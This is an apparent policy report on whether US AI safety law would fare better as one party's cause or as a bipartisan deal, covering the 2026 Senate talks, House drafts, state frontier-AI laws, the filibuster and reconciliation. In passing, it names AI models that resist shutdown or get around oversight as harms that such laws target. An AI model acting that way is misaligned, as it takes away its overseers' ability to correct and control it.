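# Would AI safety fare worse as one party's cause than as a matter of agreement between party leaders?

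## What would it mean for one party to own AI safety?

People who want the United States to pass laws against catastrophic AI risk disagree about how to deal with the two parties. Many would rather that neither party adopt the cause. They have climate policy in mind, where Democrats press for laws, Republicans resist them, and new presidents undo their predecessors' orders. *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, from the AI research group AI Impacts, warns other movements that partisanship made environmental laws harder to pass and did not make the cause more popular. Others answer that a cause with no party behind it offends nobody but is easy to ignore, and that parties have passed many lasting American laws. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, without a single Republican vote on final passage. In 1935 they pushed through the National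 Labor Relations Act, which protects the right to form unions. Both laws are still in force.

Part of the disagreement is about what "politicizing" AI safety means. Someone who warns against it may mean that voters will come to trust one party more on the issue, that the parties will take opposite sides, or only that the subject will appear in campaign ads. Any of these can happen without the others, and they have different consequences for a bill.

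### What an AI safety law would do

Here, "AI safety law" means federal statutes on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and on catastrophic harm. It covers models that help someone make a biological weapon, as well as models that act against their developer's instructions and resist shutdown. It does not cover copyright, data centers or most questions about jobs, although election campaigns tend to group all of these issues together as "AI".

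Such a law could require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, using outside testers or tests that the government designs. It could also require them to report serious incidents to an agency. A stronger law would let that agency block a model that failed its tests, or order a developer to withdraw one already on sale. The strongest proposals limit development itself. In Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), governance expert Nuala O'Connor sees support in both parties for independent testing and incident reporting, while Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability. One would expect a company to fight a power to block much harder than a reporting rule, since reporting takes some staff time but a block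 could keep its main product of the year off the market.

The alternative to a statute is a voluntary commitment by companies. In September 2026 the leading companies signed a White House accord. Franzen (2026) explains in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that the accord relies on company-run safeguards, external audits and oversight by company boards, and creates no regulator. Companies can abandon such commitments, whereas a statute binds them until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down.

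To become law, a bill has to pass the House of Representatives and the Senate in the same form and then go to the president. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to advance in the Senate, because 41 senators can refuse to end debate (the filibuster). The president can veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. A party has *unified government* when it holds the presidency, the House and the Senate. Republicans won unified government in November 2024 (GZERO Media, *Republicans win the House and elect new Senate majority leader*), but they were short of 60 votes in the Senate (GZERO Media, *Republicans regain control of the Senate*) and still needed Democrats for most legislation.

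### Trust, opposition and prominence

Political scientists use the term *issue ownership* for something much milder than what the advocates fear. The term comes from Petrocik's *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* (1996). A party owns an issue when voters think it can "handle" that issue better than its opponent can, and Petrocik describes handling as "the ability to resolve a problem of concern to voters" (quoted in Stubager and Slothuus 2013). A party gains this reputation through a record of attention to the problem. Petrocik's theory is about campaigns, and it predicts that candidates will talk about the issues on which voters already prefer their party. It makes no prediction about what the other party thinks of the goal.

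Crime is an example of an issue that one party owns even though both parties want less of it. In *Partisan Priorities* (2013), the political scientist Patrick Egan reports that Americans consistently name Republicans as the better party on crime and national security, and Democrats as the better party on education and the environment. In the chapter *Consensus Issues*, he argues that ownership matters precisely for goals so popular that neither party can risk opposing them. The parties then differ over how high to rank the goal and how to reach it. Similarly, voters could trust Democrats more to prevent an AI disaster even while many Republicans voted for mandatory testing.

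From here on, *one-party ownership* means that one party champions AI safety law and the other mostly opposes it. This is the situation advocates disagree about. A lead in the polls is not enough to show that it exists. The evidence has to include what the other party's leaders and legislators say and how they vote.

The mild condition may still lead to the strong one. Egan finds that parties in power favor the issues they own with legislation and spending, but also tend to be ideologically rigid on those issues and pay less attention to what citizens want. This can last for decades, as it has with taxes. According to Egan, the public consistently rated Republicans better on taxes in surveys from 1981 to 2012. Conservatives blamed George H. W. Bush's defeat in 1992 on his acceptance of a tax increase, and over the next twenty years no Republican in Congress voted for another broad-based increase.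 If Democrats came to own AI safety in the same way, they would probably give it more of their time in office, but they might also write AI safety bills that few Republicans could support.

*Salience*, the third factor, is how much voters care about an issue compared with others. An issue can be prominent while neither party has a reputation on it, or belong firmly to one party when few voters are thinking about it. AI's salience in the 2026 midterm campaign is hard to judge. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says AI was rarely the headline issue, whereas Sanders, quoted in Newsweek, called it a major issue all over the country. They may both be right, since candidates in many places had to answer for unpopular data centers, though that is different from campaigning on catastrophic risk.

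On trust, the polls from the autumn of 2026 do not agree even about which party is ahead:

- A New York Times/Siena poll in September put Republicans ahead on AI by 42% to 40%, which Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, notes is within the margin of error.
- Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%.
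- In early October, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) had them ahead by 32% to 23%, with 44% trusting neither party or unsure.

Some of the spread must come from the wording of the questions. Navigator, for example, asked about "Trump and Republicans" together, which ties the party to an unpopular president. The share of voters who pick neither party is more telling. In Quinnipiac's poll, 29% saw no difference between the parties on AI or had no opinion, compared with 14% on health care, where Democrats led by 55% to 31%. In Navigator's, 44% picked neither party on AI, compared with 20% on immigration. Democrats seem to own health care as an issue, but neither party seems to own AI, at least so far. The pollsters also asked about AI in general, so a voter who preferred Republicans may have been thinking about competition with China,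 and one who preferred Democrats about jobs.

The parties have not lined up on opposite sides, though there are signs that they are starting to. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) describes President Trump as wanting to build as fast as possible and having no patience with talk of disaster. Rothschild says other Republicans have been more nuanced and finds the Democrats "all over the map". But four days before the election, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Democrats were turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry for the next presidential race. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay from within the AI safety movement, argues that the subject already looks somewhat left-wing to outsiders and that Republican votes will matter a great deal even when Republicans lose elections.

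### Agreement among voters and agreement among leaders

Voters largely agree on AI safety laws. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac finding that 91% of Americans want safety guardrails for AI. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July 2026 survey that found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test for developers.

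In Washington, by contrast, lawmakers had little agreement on what to do during the same months (Nix, 2026, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*). Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, argued that neither party was willing to take on the industry, whatever its voters wanted. Senators from both parties were preparing a safety bill in early September (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*), but their talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

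The gap makes sense because "guardrails" are a consensus goal in Egan's sense, like less crime. A person can favor them without having any view on whether an agency should be able to stop a release. Legislators have to settle that question in writing, with the companies and the president watching. This report therefore compares one-party ownership with *elite bipartisan consensus*, in which the leaders and key legislators of both parties agree on the substance of a policy, even one on a technical subject that few voters have heard of. Such consensus can be missing when nine in ten voters say yes in a poll.

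AI safety could also end up with neither a party behind it nor an agreement between party leaders, a possibility both sides of the dispute tend to forget. Keeping the issue away from the Democrats does not by itself produce a deal with the Republicans. An advocate who turns down a party's help has to ask how likely a deal is, and how likely it is that nothing passes.

### Four yardsticks

"Better" can mean at least four things here, and the two routes may rank differently on each.

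The chance of passage is the probability that some AI safety bill becomes federal law. Strength is what the law requires of companies and what happens to them if they refuse. It has to be measured against the rules that would otherwise apply, because a federal law can override state laws on the same subject (preemption), and a weak federal law that overrode stronger state ones would leave the public less protected than before. Durability is how long the law stays in force with its main provisions working. If a testing agency created by the law loses its staff, that counts as a failure of durability even if nobody has repealed the law. The time until the law takes effect runs to the day a company actually has to comply, so it includes the months or years an agency needs to write detailed rules.

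These conflict with one another. Members of the other party usually want something in return for their votes, and sponsors often soften the bill to win them over, so a broad coalition may make a bill more likely to pass but weaker. A party with unified government can keep more of its own text, but it has to wait until it wins that control, and the other party may undo its work after the next election.

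In one hypothetical, leaders of both parties agree in 2027 on an incident-reporting law that takes effect in 2028 and lasts twenty years. In another, one party waits for unified government in 2029 and passes a law giving an agency the power, starting in 2030, to block dangerous models, but its successors gut the agency in 2033. If the first really dangerous model is ready for release in 2028, only the reporting law exists, so the government learns about the model but can't stop it. If the model comes in 2031, the agency could prevent a catastrophe that would only be reported under the first law. If it comes in 2036, the agency is too weak to stop it. Which law is better depends on when the danger arrives, and people can disagree about that even if they agree about how Congress works.

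Judging a route only by how long its laws last is also risky, because that ignores the attempts that never passed. Suppose bipartisan laws last twice as long as party-line laws, which pass with all or nearly all of their votes from one party. An advocate could still do worse by waiting for a bipartisan law if the wait produced one only one time in five.

### The position in December 2026

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Balance of power latest*). They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to Franzen. An early count gave them 53 senators, including two independents (Newsroom America, 2026, *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check*), fewer than the 60 needed to end a filibuster. The new Congress meets in January 2027. Trump keeps his veto until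 his term ends in January 2029 (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*), and he has promised to use it against the Democrats' agenda (PBS News, 2026, *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races*). While he is in office, an AI safety law needs either his signature or enough Republican votes to override him.

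## How have the two routes fared for AI safety so far?

By early December 2026 neither route had produced a federal AI safety law. The bipartisan route came closer. In September Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a senior Democrat, were negotiating a bill to bind the largest AI companies, but the parties could not agree on who should test the models and who should write the rules. The one-party route has hardly been available in Washington, because Democrats, who have shown more interest in such laws, have been in the minority in both chambers since January 2025. That route has been available in California and New York, where Democrats run the whole state government, and both states have passed laws on frontier AI.

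### The Senate talks

Congress first gave the subject sustained attention in 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, wanted support from both parties. He and three colleagues, one Democrat and two Republicans, held nine closed forums where senators heard from company heads, researchers and civil society groups. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call the secrecy a consequential mistake, and they objected to it in a letter to Schumer at the time. The forums led to a policy roadmap in May 2024 but to no binding rules for developers. It is hard to know whether open hearings would have achieved more. In the same Congress, Thune and Klobuchar took a bill on AI innovation and accountability through the ordinary committee process, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) recounts.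 The bill cleared committee but never became law.

The 2026 talks built on that bill. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so the terms come from people close to the talks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarizes what two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks told Reuters. The draft would have applied only to the most capable models, such as those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. It had these main parts:

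- **A duty of care.** Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.
- **Reporting.** Thune described a requirement that companies report serious risks in their frontier models and plan how to deal with them.
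- **A power to block.** The government could stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were still discussing how far this power should go.
- **Preemption.** The federal law would override state AI laws.

A power to block models is much stronger than most of what Congress has considered, but its effectiveness depended on testing, and the two parties disagreed about that. *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 23 September 2026) reports an interview in which Thune said that the bill's language let companies opt into testing before release, while Democrats wanted to make it mandatory. Klobuchar had said that any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. If testing is optional, an agency deciding whether to block a model may have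 little to go on except what the developer chooses to show it. The commerce secretary could ask for proof of precautions, but that proof would also come from the company.

Thune's other sticking point was rulemaking. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted the Commerce Department to be able to write binding AI rules, and Thune worried that this could give the executive branch too much power. Their positions make more sense over a longer period than in the short term, when a Trump appointee would have been the first to use the powers Cantwell wanted. Without rulemaking authority, the law's requirements would stay roughly as Congress wrote them, and Congress would have to legislate again whenever the technology outgrew them.

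The talks' prospects rose and fell within about three weeks. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, had already cancelled one markup (the session where a committee amends a bill and votes on it) before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. On 9 September Cantwell posted her concerns on X. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected the talks to be difficult, a day after reporting that senators might introduce the bill the following week. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, then publicly called for companies to slow the pace of frontier development, having first phoned Thune to discuss AI safety. Thune and Klobuchar spoke about their bill on the night of 12 September.

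The bill did not advance after the warnings. On 14 September President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said the next day that he saw no solution far enough along to get a vote, and several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly lunch. On 23 September Klobuchar was still trying to win over more Democratic co-sponsors, including Cantwell. By 29 September, according to Everett and Gold, both Cruz and Klobuchar were saying that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

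The bill met obstacles in both parties. Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz were all working on it, and the two objections Thune named came from Democrats who thought it too weak. Trump's hostility must have made it harder to recruit Republicans, though Thune told Kight that the president was "not really dug in" and mainly preferred companies to secure their own systems. Time was also short. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, said an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably during the lame duck too. Democrats who expected to gain seats in November may also have seen little reason to settle for optional testing in September. This last point is a guess, but bipartisan deals late in a Congress often face that problem.

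### Preemption as the price of a deal

Both of the main bipartisan efforts of 2026 included preemption of state AI laws. Companies would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, and many Republicans agree. After the Senate rejected a 2025 attempt to use the budget process to bar state AI laws, supporters of preemption needed Democratic votes and had to offer something in return. Cantwell opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, which leaves room for a trade in which a stronger federal law replaces the state ones.

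Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to write such a trade into a House bill. On 4 June 2026, they and two more members from each party released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the main safety duties would fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. These companies would have to publish a framework stating whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft, respond to serious incidents, and handle risks from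 their internal use of AI, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

In return, for three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still regulate how people use and deploy models. According to a document from Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. The bill contains no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it.

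Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's bipartisanship and its attention to loss of control, but thought it too weak to justify overriding the states. Both groups want federal AI safety law, but they would not accept preemption to get this one.

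The sponsors carried on with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. In July, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported its introduction as a stand-alone measure taken from the June draft. Roll Call's September report still described the Obernolte–Trahan measure as preempting state laws on AI development for three years, and said this made it unpopular with some safety advocates and certain Democrats. House Republican leaders gave no sign that they would keep the chamber in session to work on it. Obernolte told Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*, that he doubted extra weeks in September would make the difference.

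Other bipartisan proposals avoid some of these disputes by being narrower. A bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the Energy Department set up a program to test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control. In mid-September the two pressed congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). In the House, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want to require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Roll Call reported in September that none of the bipartisan bills had enough support to reach the floor.

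The newest bipartisan effort is the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a group of members who plan to promote bipartisan safety legislation. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) announced it on 19 November. Whitesides and Don Beyer are Democrats, while Moran is the Republican co-chair. The caucus also wants to bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief Congress after AI security incidents. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) counts seven Republicans among the 26 founding members and calls that notable, given the White House's opposition to regulation. It is notable, but the seven are only about 3% of House Republicans, and the 19 Democrats are less than a tenth of House Democrats. Joining the caucus also does not commit members to vote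 for mandatory testing.

### What Democrats have tried on their own

In September 2026 Senate Democrats also put forward a bill for an AI Safety Board, and Cruz blocked it. This is weak evidence of how Democrats would fare with a majority, since a minority party cannot get a bill through the Senate without help from the other side. In the same month Cruz was working with Klobuchar and Thune on catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, so he was willing to negotiate a law on the subject even though he blocked this one.

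Meanwhile, the administration offered voluntary measures. At the start of June, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, and the White House accord followed in September. These steps fit Thune's account of what the president prefers. They also give Republicans an answer when Democrats accuse them of doing nothing, so Republicans may feel less urgency to pass a statute.

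The most ambitious proposal on the Democratic side comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Basu reports that it would enforce the ban and the pause that Sanders has called for with prison terms of up to 20 years. It is far stronger than every bipartisan draft, but it has almost no chance of passing while Trump holds the veto. It would also struggle among Democrats, many of whom want to regulate the technology while keeping ahead of China. The proposal can still affect other bills, by making mandatory testing look moderate or by letting opponents portray all safety law as a ban. Whitesides complained when launching the caucus that Washington too often frames the debate as a choice between doing nothing and banning AI.

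### Where Democrats had the votes

Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and to follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The state cannot order its own tests or stop a release.

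Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Democrats sponsored both state laws, but only California's passed on a roughly party-line vote. Its Senate, with 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans, gave SB 53 final approval by 29 to 8. New York's RAISE Act passed the Senate by 58 to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22. Democrats held 41 seats in that Senate and 103 in that Assembly, so even if all of them voted yes, at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members did too. This suggests that Republicans outside Washington do not automatically oppose AI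 safety rules, at least when their votes are not needed and few people are watching.

Democrats fully controlled both state governments, but their own governors rejected or removed the strictest parts of the party's bills. Newsom vetoed a stronger California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act only after winning changes that cut the highest fine from $30 million to $3 million and dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

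Even so, the states have passed binding laws and Congress has not. California's rules were in force less than a year after the bill was introduced. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Congress, because neither state requires a supermajority to end debate and neither legislature faced a hostile executive. The two laws show that Democrats will pass frontier AI rules when they have the power, and that these rules tend to be about transparency and reporting.

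The Obernolte–Trahan draft uses the same $500 million revenue line as California's SB 53, and the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion for a catastrophe, so much of it would be familiar to a company that already complies with the state law. The gains would be fines that grow by the day, nationwide application and, in the FRONTIER Act, audits, which SB 53 does not require. But states would be unable to write stricter rules on model development for three years. If Congress used those years to pass something stronger, the trade might be fair. If it did nothing, as it has since 2023, the country would have blocked its most productive lawmakers on AI safety from going further, in return for a modest improvement.

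### The splits inside the parties

Republicans disagree about whether the danger is real and about who should control the response. Trump has called the fears a "hoax" and insists he already has tremendous power over the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson thinks the industry's warnings are overstated and says companies can regulate themselves, though he has also said "we may need to do something". But Thune told Kight that "the threats are real" and wants light-touch guardrails. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, rejected the word "hoax" but would start with industry-led rules, some of which Congress could then write into law. Kennedy's own bill calls for a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control.

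Hawley goes further than any of them. He thinks the administration is already doing some informal testing, and he wants a law to keep it going. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. Republican voters and candidates who worry about AI therefore have well-known figures to follow, but the president, the most powerful Republican, is against them.

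Democrats mostly agree that the danger is serious but disagree about the remedy. Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House minority and is now the party's choice for Speaker, called in September for slowing the pace of development. Yet he also cited Trahan's work, which includes an unpopular preemption clause, as an example of what his party was doing. According to Gioino (2026), *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*, the Colorado senator wants to race China while regulating frontier models the way nuclear weapons and airplanes are regulated. He is a moderate, but he has also asked his colleagues to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems autonomously build better versions of themselves. Unlike Sanders, he wants the industry to keep advancing.

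### How far one party owns the issue

Since the election, Democrats have started to compete for voters' trust on AI, which is ownership in Petrocik's mild sense. On 19 November the Office of Sen. Hickenlooper (2026) released a letter to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two rivals for Senate majority leader. Hickenlooper names AI safety as one of three priorities for what he calls a "two-year audition" before the presidential election. He proposes a select committee on AI, partly because it would position Democrats "as the party Americans trust". He also thinks the party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, still short of 60. The next day Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to establish guardrails quickly in the next Congress. On 4 December Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing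 AI’s worst harms* (2026) described the party as turning to the technology's worst dangers.

One-party ownership, the stronger condition, is about half met. Democratic leaders now champion AI safety law, though they have not settled on a bill. President Trump and the Republican Speaker are mostly opposed, but the Republican Senate leader, Thune, has spent years on a safety bill, and Republicans are lead sponsors of most of the other serious proposals. The best evidence would come from a floor vote in Congress on mandatory testing, where Republicans would have to choose between Thune's position and Trump's. None of the bills had reached a floor vote when the September talks stalled.

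From 3 January 2027, Democrats will control the floor in both chambers and can subpoena companies (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). They could use their control of the floor to force such a vote, which might expose a Republican split or end it. Early signals suggest that they will seek Republican partners. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen, as leader, would begin by moving bipartisan AI bills through the Senate. However, his plan also includes mandatory independent evaluation, which is close to what Thune would not accept in September.

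## What can a party pass without votes from the other side?

A party that controls the House, the Senate and the presidency can change taxes and spending without votes from the other party. To pass most other laws alone, it needs 60 Senate seats, and parties almost never win that many. Republicans have not held 60 in the past half-century, as Gould notes in *The Senate's Shadow Doctrine* (2024), and Democrats last did for part of the 2009–2011 Congress. An AI safety law would consist mostly of orders to companies, which are its most important parts and would be the hardest for a party to pass alone.

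### How 41 senators can stop a bill

The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains that filibusters are possible because the Senate has no motion that lets a simple majority end debate and vote on a bill. A senator who gets the floor can usually speak for as long as he or she likes, and the Senate cannot vote while any senator still wants to speak.

Senators can stop a filibuster through *cloture*, a vote to limit debate. Sixteen senators sign a motion, and the Senate normally votes on it two session days later. If 60 senators agree, the Senate can spend up to 30 more hours on the bill, and senators can offer only relevant amendments that they submitted in writing before the cloture vote. The bill itself then needs a simple majority to pass.

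Opponents can usually filibuster a bill twice, first on the motion to take it up and then on the bill itself. Semafor's *How the Senate will take up the voter ID bill* explains that a bill arriving as a "message" from the House needs only 50 votes to reach the Senate floor, though it still needs 60 to end debate. House Democrats could presumably send an AI bill to the Senate this way in 2027, which would guarantee a public debate but not passage.

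Senators once had to keep talking to sustain a filibuster. Now they can just object, and the majority has to find 60 votes. Some reformers want to bring back the "talking filibuster", and a few think the majority could do so without changing any rule. Under an existing rule, each senator can make only two speeches on the same question in one "legislative day", which the leadership can stretch over many calendar days. But 44 opponents would still have 88 speeches, of any length, and each new amendment they offered would entitle them to two more each. The website Legislative Procedure blames gridlock less on the filibuster than on senators who won't take on the burden of such a fight. It may be right, but the most recent evidence is thin. Democracy Docket's *Senate rejects bid to revive SAVE America Act* (2026) reports that Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, called for this tactic in the spring of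 2026 and then did not insist on it.

### The exception for budgets

Congress created *reconciliation* in 1974 to make it easier to bring taxes and spending into line with its budget plans. It begins with a budget resolution, which the House and Senate must both adopt but the president does not sign. The resolution instructs committees to write legislation that changes spending or revenue by set amounts. The Budget Committees combine the results into one bill without rewriting them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2022) explains that the Senate can debate this bill for only 20 hours, so opponents cannot filibuster it and 51 votes are enough. The president can still veto it.

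Majorities soon began to put other things into these bills. In 1985 Senator Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, complained that a single bill contained 122 items that had no place there, and the Senate adopted his remedy by 96 to 0. Under the Byrd rule, a senator can object to a provision that fails any of six tests. A provision fails if:

1. it changes neither spending nor revenue, nor the terms on which the government spends or collects money;
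2. it raises spending or cuts revenue when the committee has not met its instructions;
3. it lies outside the jurisdiction of the committee that submitted it;
4. its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its other effects;
5. it would increase the deficit after the years that the budget plan covers, usually ten at most;
6. it changes Social Security.

Keeping a provision that breaks the rule takes 60 votes, the same number needed to end a filibuster. Between 1985 and August 2022, senators raised 83 formal objections under the rule, and 73 of them succeeded at least in part. The Senate rejected 60 of 69 motions to waive the rule, even though 23 of the failed motions received at least 51 votes.

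Most disputes never get that far. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who advises on the chamber's rules, hears arguments from both parties' staff in private sessions called "Byrd baths". The majority usually drops or rewrites whatever she advises against. The presiding officer can ignore her, and opponents would then need 60 votes to overturn the decision, so the rule depends partly on custom. Majorities can also influence the budget estimates. In 2025 Republicans used the Budget Committee's authority over estimates to count the extension of expiring tax cuts as free. That helped them with the test on long-term deficits, but it would do little to help pass a regulation.

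The "merely incidental" test is the hardest to predict and the most important for AI. The parliamentarian compares a provision's effect on the budget, as estimated by Congress's economists, with its other effects. Gould thinks the wording should protect a provision whose impact is 40% budgetary, because 40% is more than incidental. In practice the parliamentarian has been stricter, asking whether the policy change "substantially outweighs" the budgetary effect.

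A provision may be ruled out of reconciliation even if it would have a large effect on the budget. In 2021 Democrats tried to use reconciliation to raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour. The Congressional Budget Office expected this to add $54 billion to deficits over ten years, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled it out. She seldom explains her decisions at length, so Gould worked out her office's habits from published rulings and interviews with Senate staff. The office is more likely to accept provisions that affect the budget directly and use existing programs than ones that give orders to private parties or target particular companies. The minimum wage increase was an order to private employers, and most of its effect on the budget was indirect, through prices, wages and benefit claims.

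### The 2025 attempt to bar state AI laws

Republicans tested these limits with AI policy in 2025, in their budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The version the House passed on 22 May would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decision systems for ten years. It also would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with AI, but the ban on state laws did not depend on that money. A ban by itself was unlikely to survive the Byrd rule, because stopping a state from enforcing its own laws neither spends nor raises federal money.

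In June, Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on a grant. His draft added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, a $42.45 billion fund for internet connections that Congress set up in 2021, and required any state that wanted the new money to suspend its AI laws. The provision now changed the terms on which the government spends money, which the rule permits. Legislative Procedure recommends that senators draft provisions this way to get past the rule's most subjective tests.

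The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, let the rewritten provision stay in the bill. A few days later she asked Cruz to make clear that the condition applied only to the new $500 million. Opponents, including Maria Cantwell, had warned that his wording could put the whole fund at risk. California's share of the original fund was about $1.9 billion, while an equal split of the new money among fifty states would have given it only $10 million. California could have turned that down and kept its laws.

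The parliamentarian had allowed the provision, but it did not have the votes. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for laws on child safety and on AI imitations of people's voices. She then backed out and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the provision. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 to 1 in the early hours of 1 July. Even Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis voted against. The margin probably exaggerates how unpopular the provision was among Republicans, because its supporters had little reason to vote for it once it was sure to lose. Removing it took only a simple majority, so with 53 Republicans in the Senate, four defections were enough.

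House Republicans used the same method in July 2026 for the SAVE America Act, President Trump's bill to require proof of citizenship to register to vote. Cappelletti and Jalonick (2026) report in *Trump demands Senate cancel August break* that the House approved a budget framework with $10 billion for voting changes in line with the bill. Senate Republicans did not have the votes for the framework either.

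### Which AI safety provisions would fit

Of the entries below, only the one on grant conditions is based on a ruling about AI policy. The others are inferences from the Byrd rule and the habits Gould describes, and a parliamentarian could disagree with any of them.

| Provision | Could it pass through reconciliation? | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for a federal testing body | Very likely | It spends federal money directly | Inference |
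| Tax on large training runs | Probably, if it raises substantial revenue | Taxes are budgetary, but only a few companies would pay this one | Inference |
| Safety conditions on new grants | Probably | They set the terms of federal spending, and recipients can refuse | 2025 ruling on broadband grants; inference for other grants |
| Licensing of developers | Unlikely | Any fee would be small beside the order to get a license | Inference |
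| Mandatory testing before release | Unlikely | It is an order to private companies and hardly affects the budget | Inference |
| Liability for harm | Unlikely | Most of the money would pass between private parties | Inference |
| Power to block a release | Very unlikely | It is almost purely regulatory | Inference |

Funding for an AI testing office is the easiest measure for one party to pass alone. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Introduction to Budget Reconciliation* notes that some reconciliation bills have added money to programs that Congress usually funds through annual spending bills. A party could therefore give a testing office several years of funding at once. But the office would have no right to examine a model without the developer's consent.

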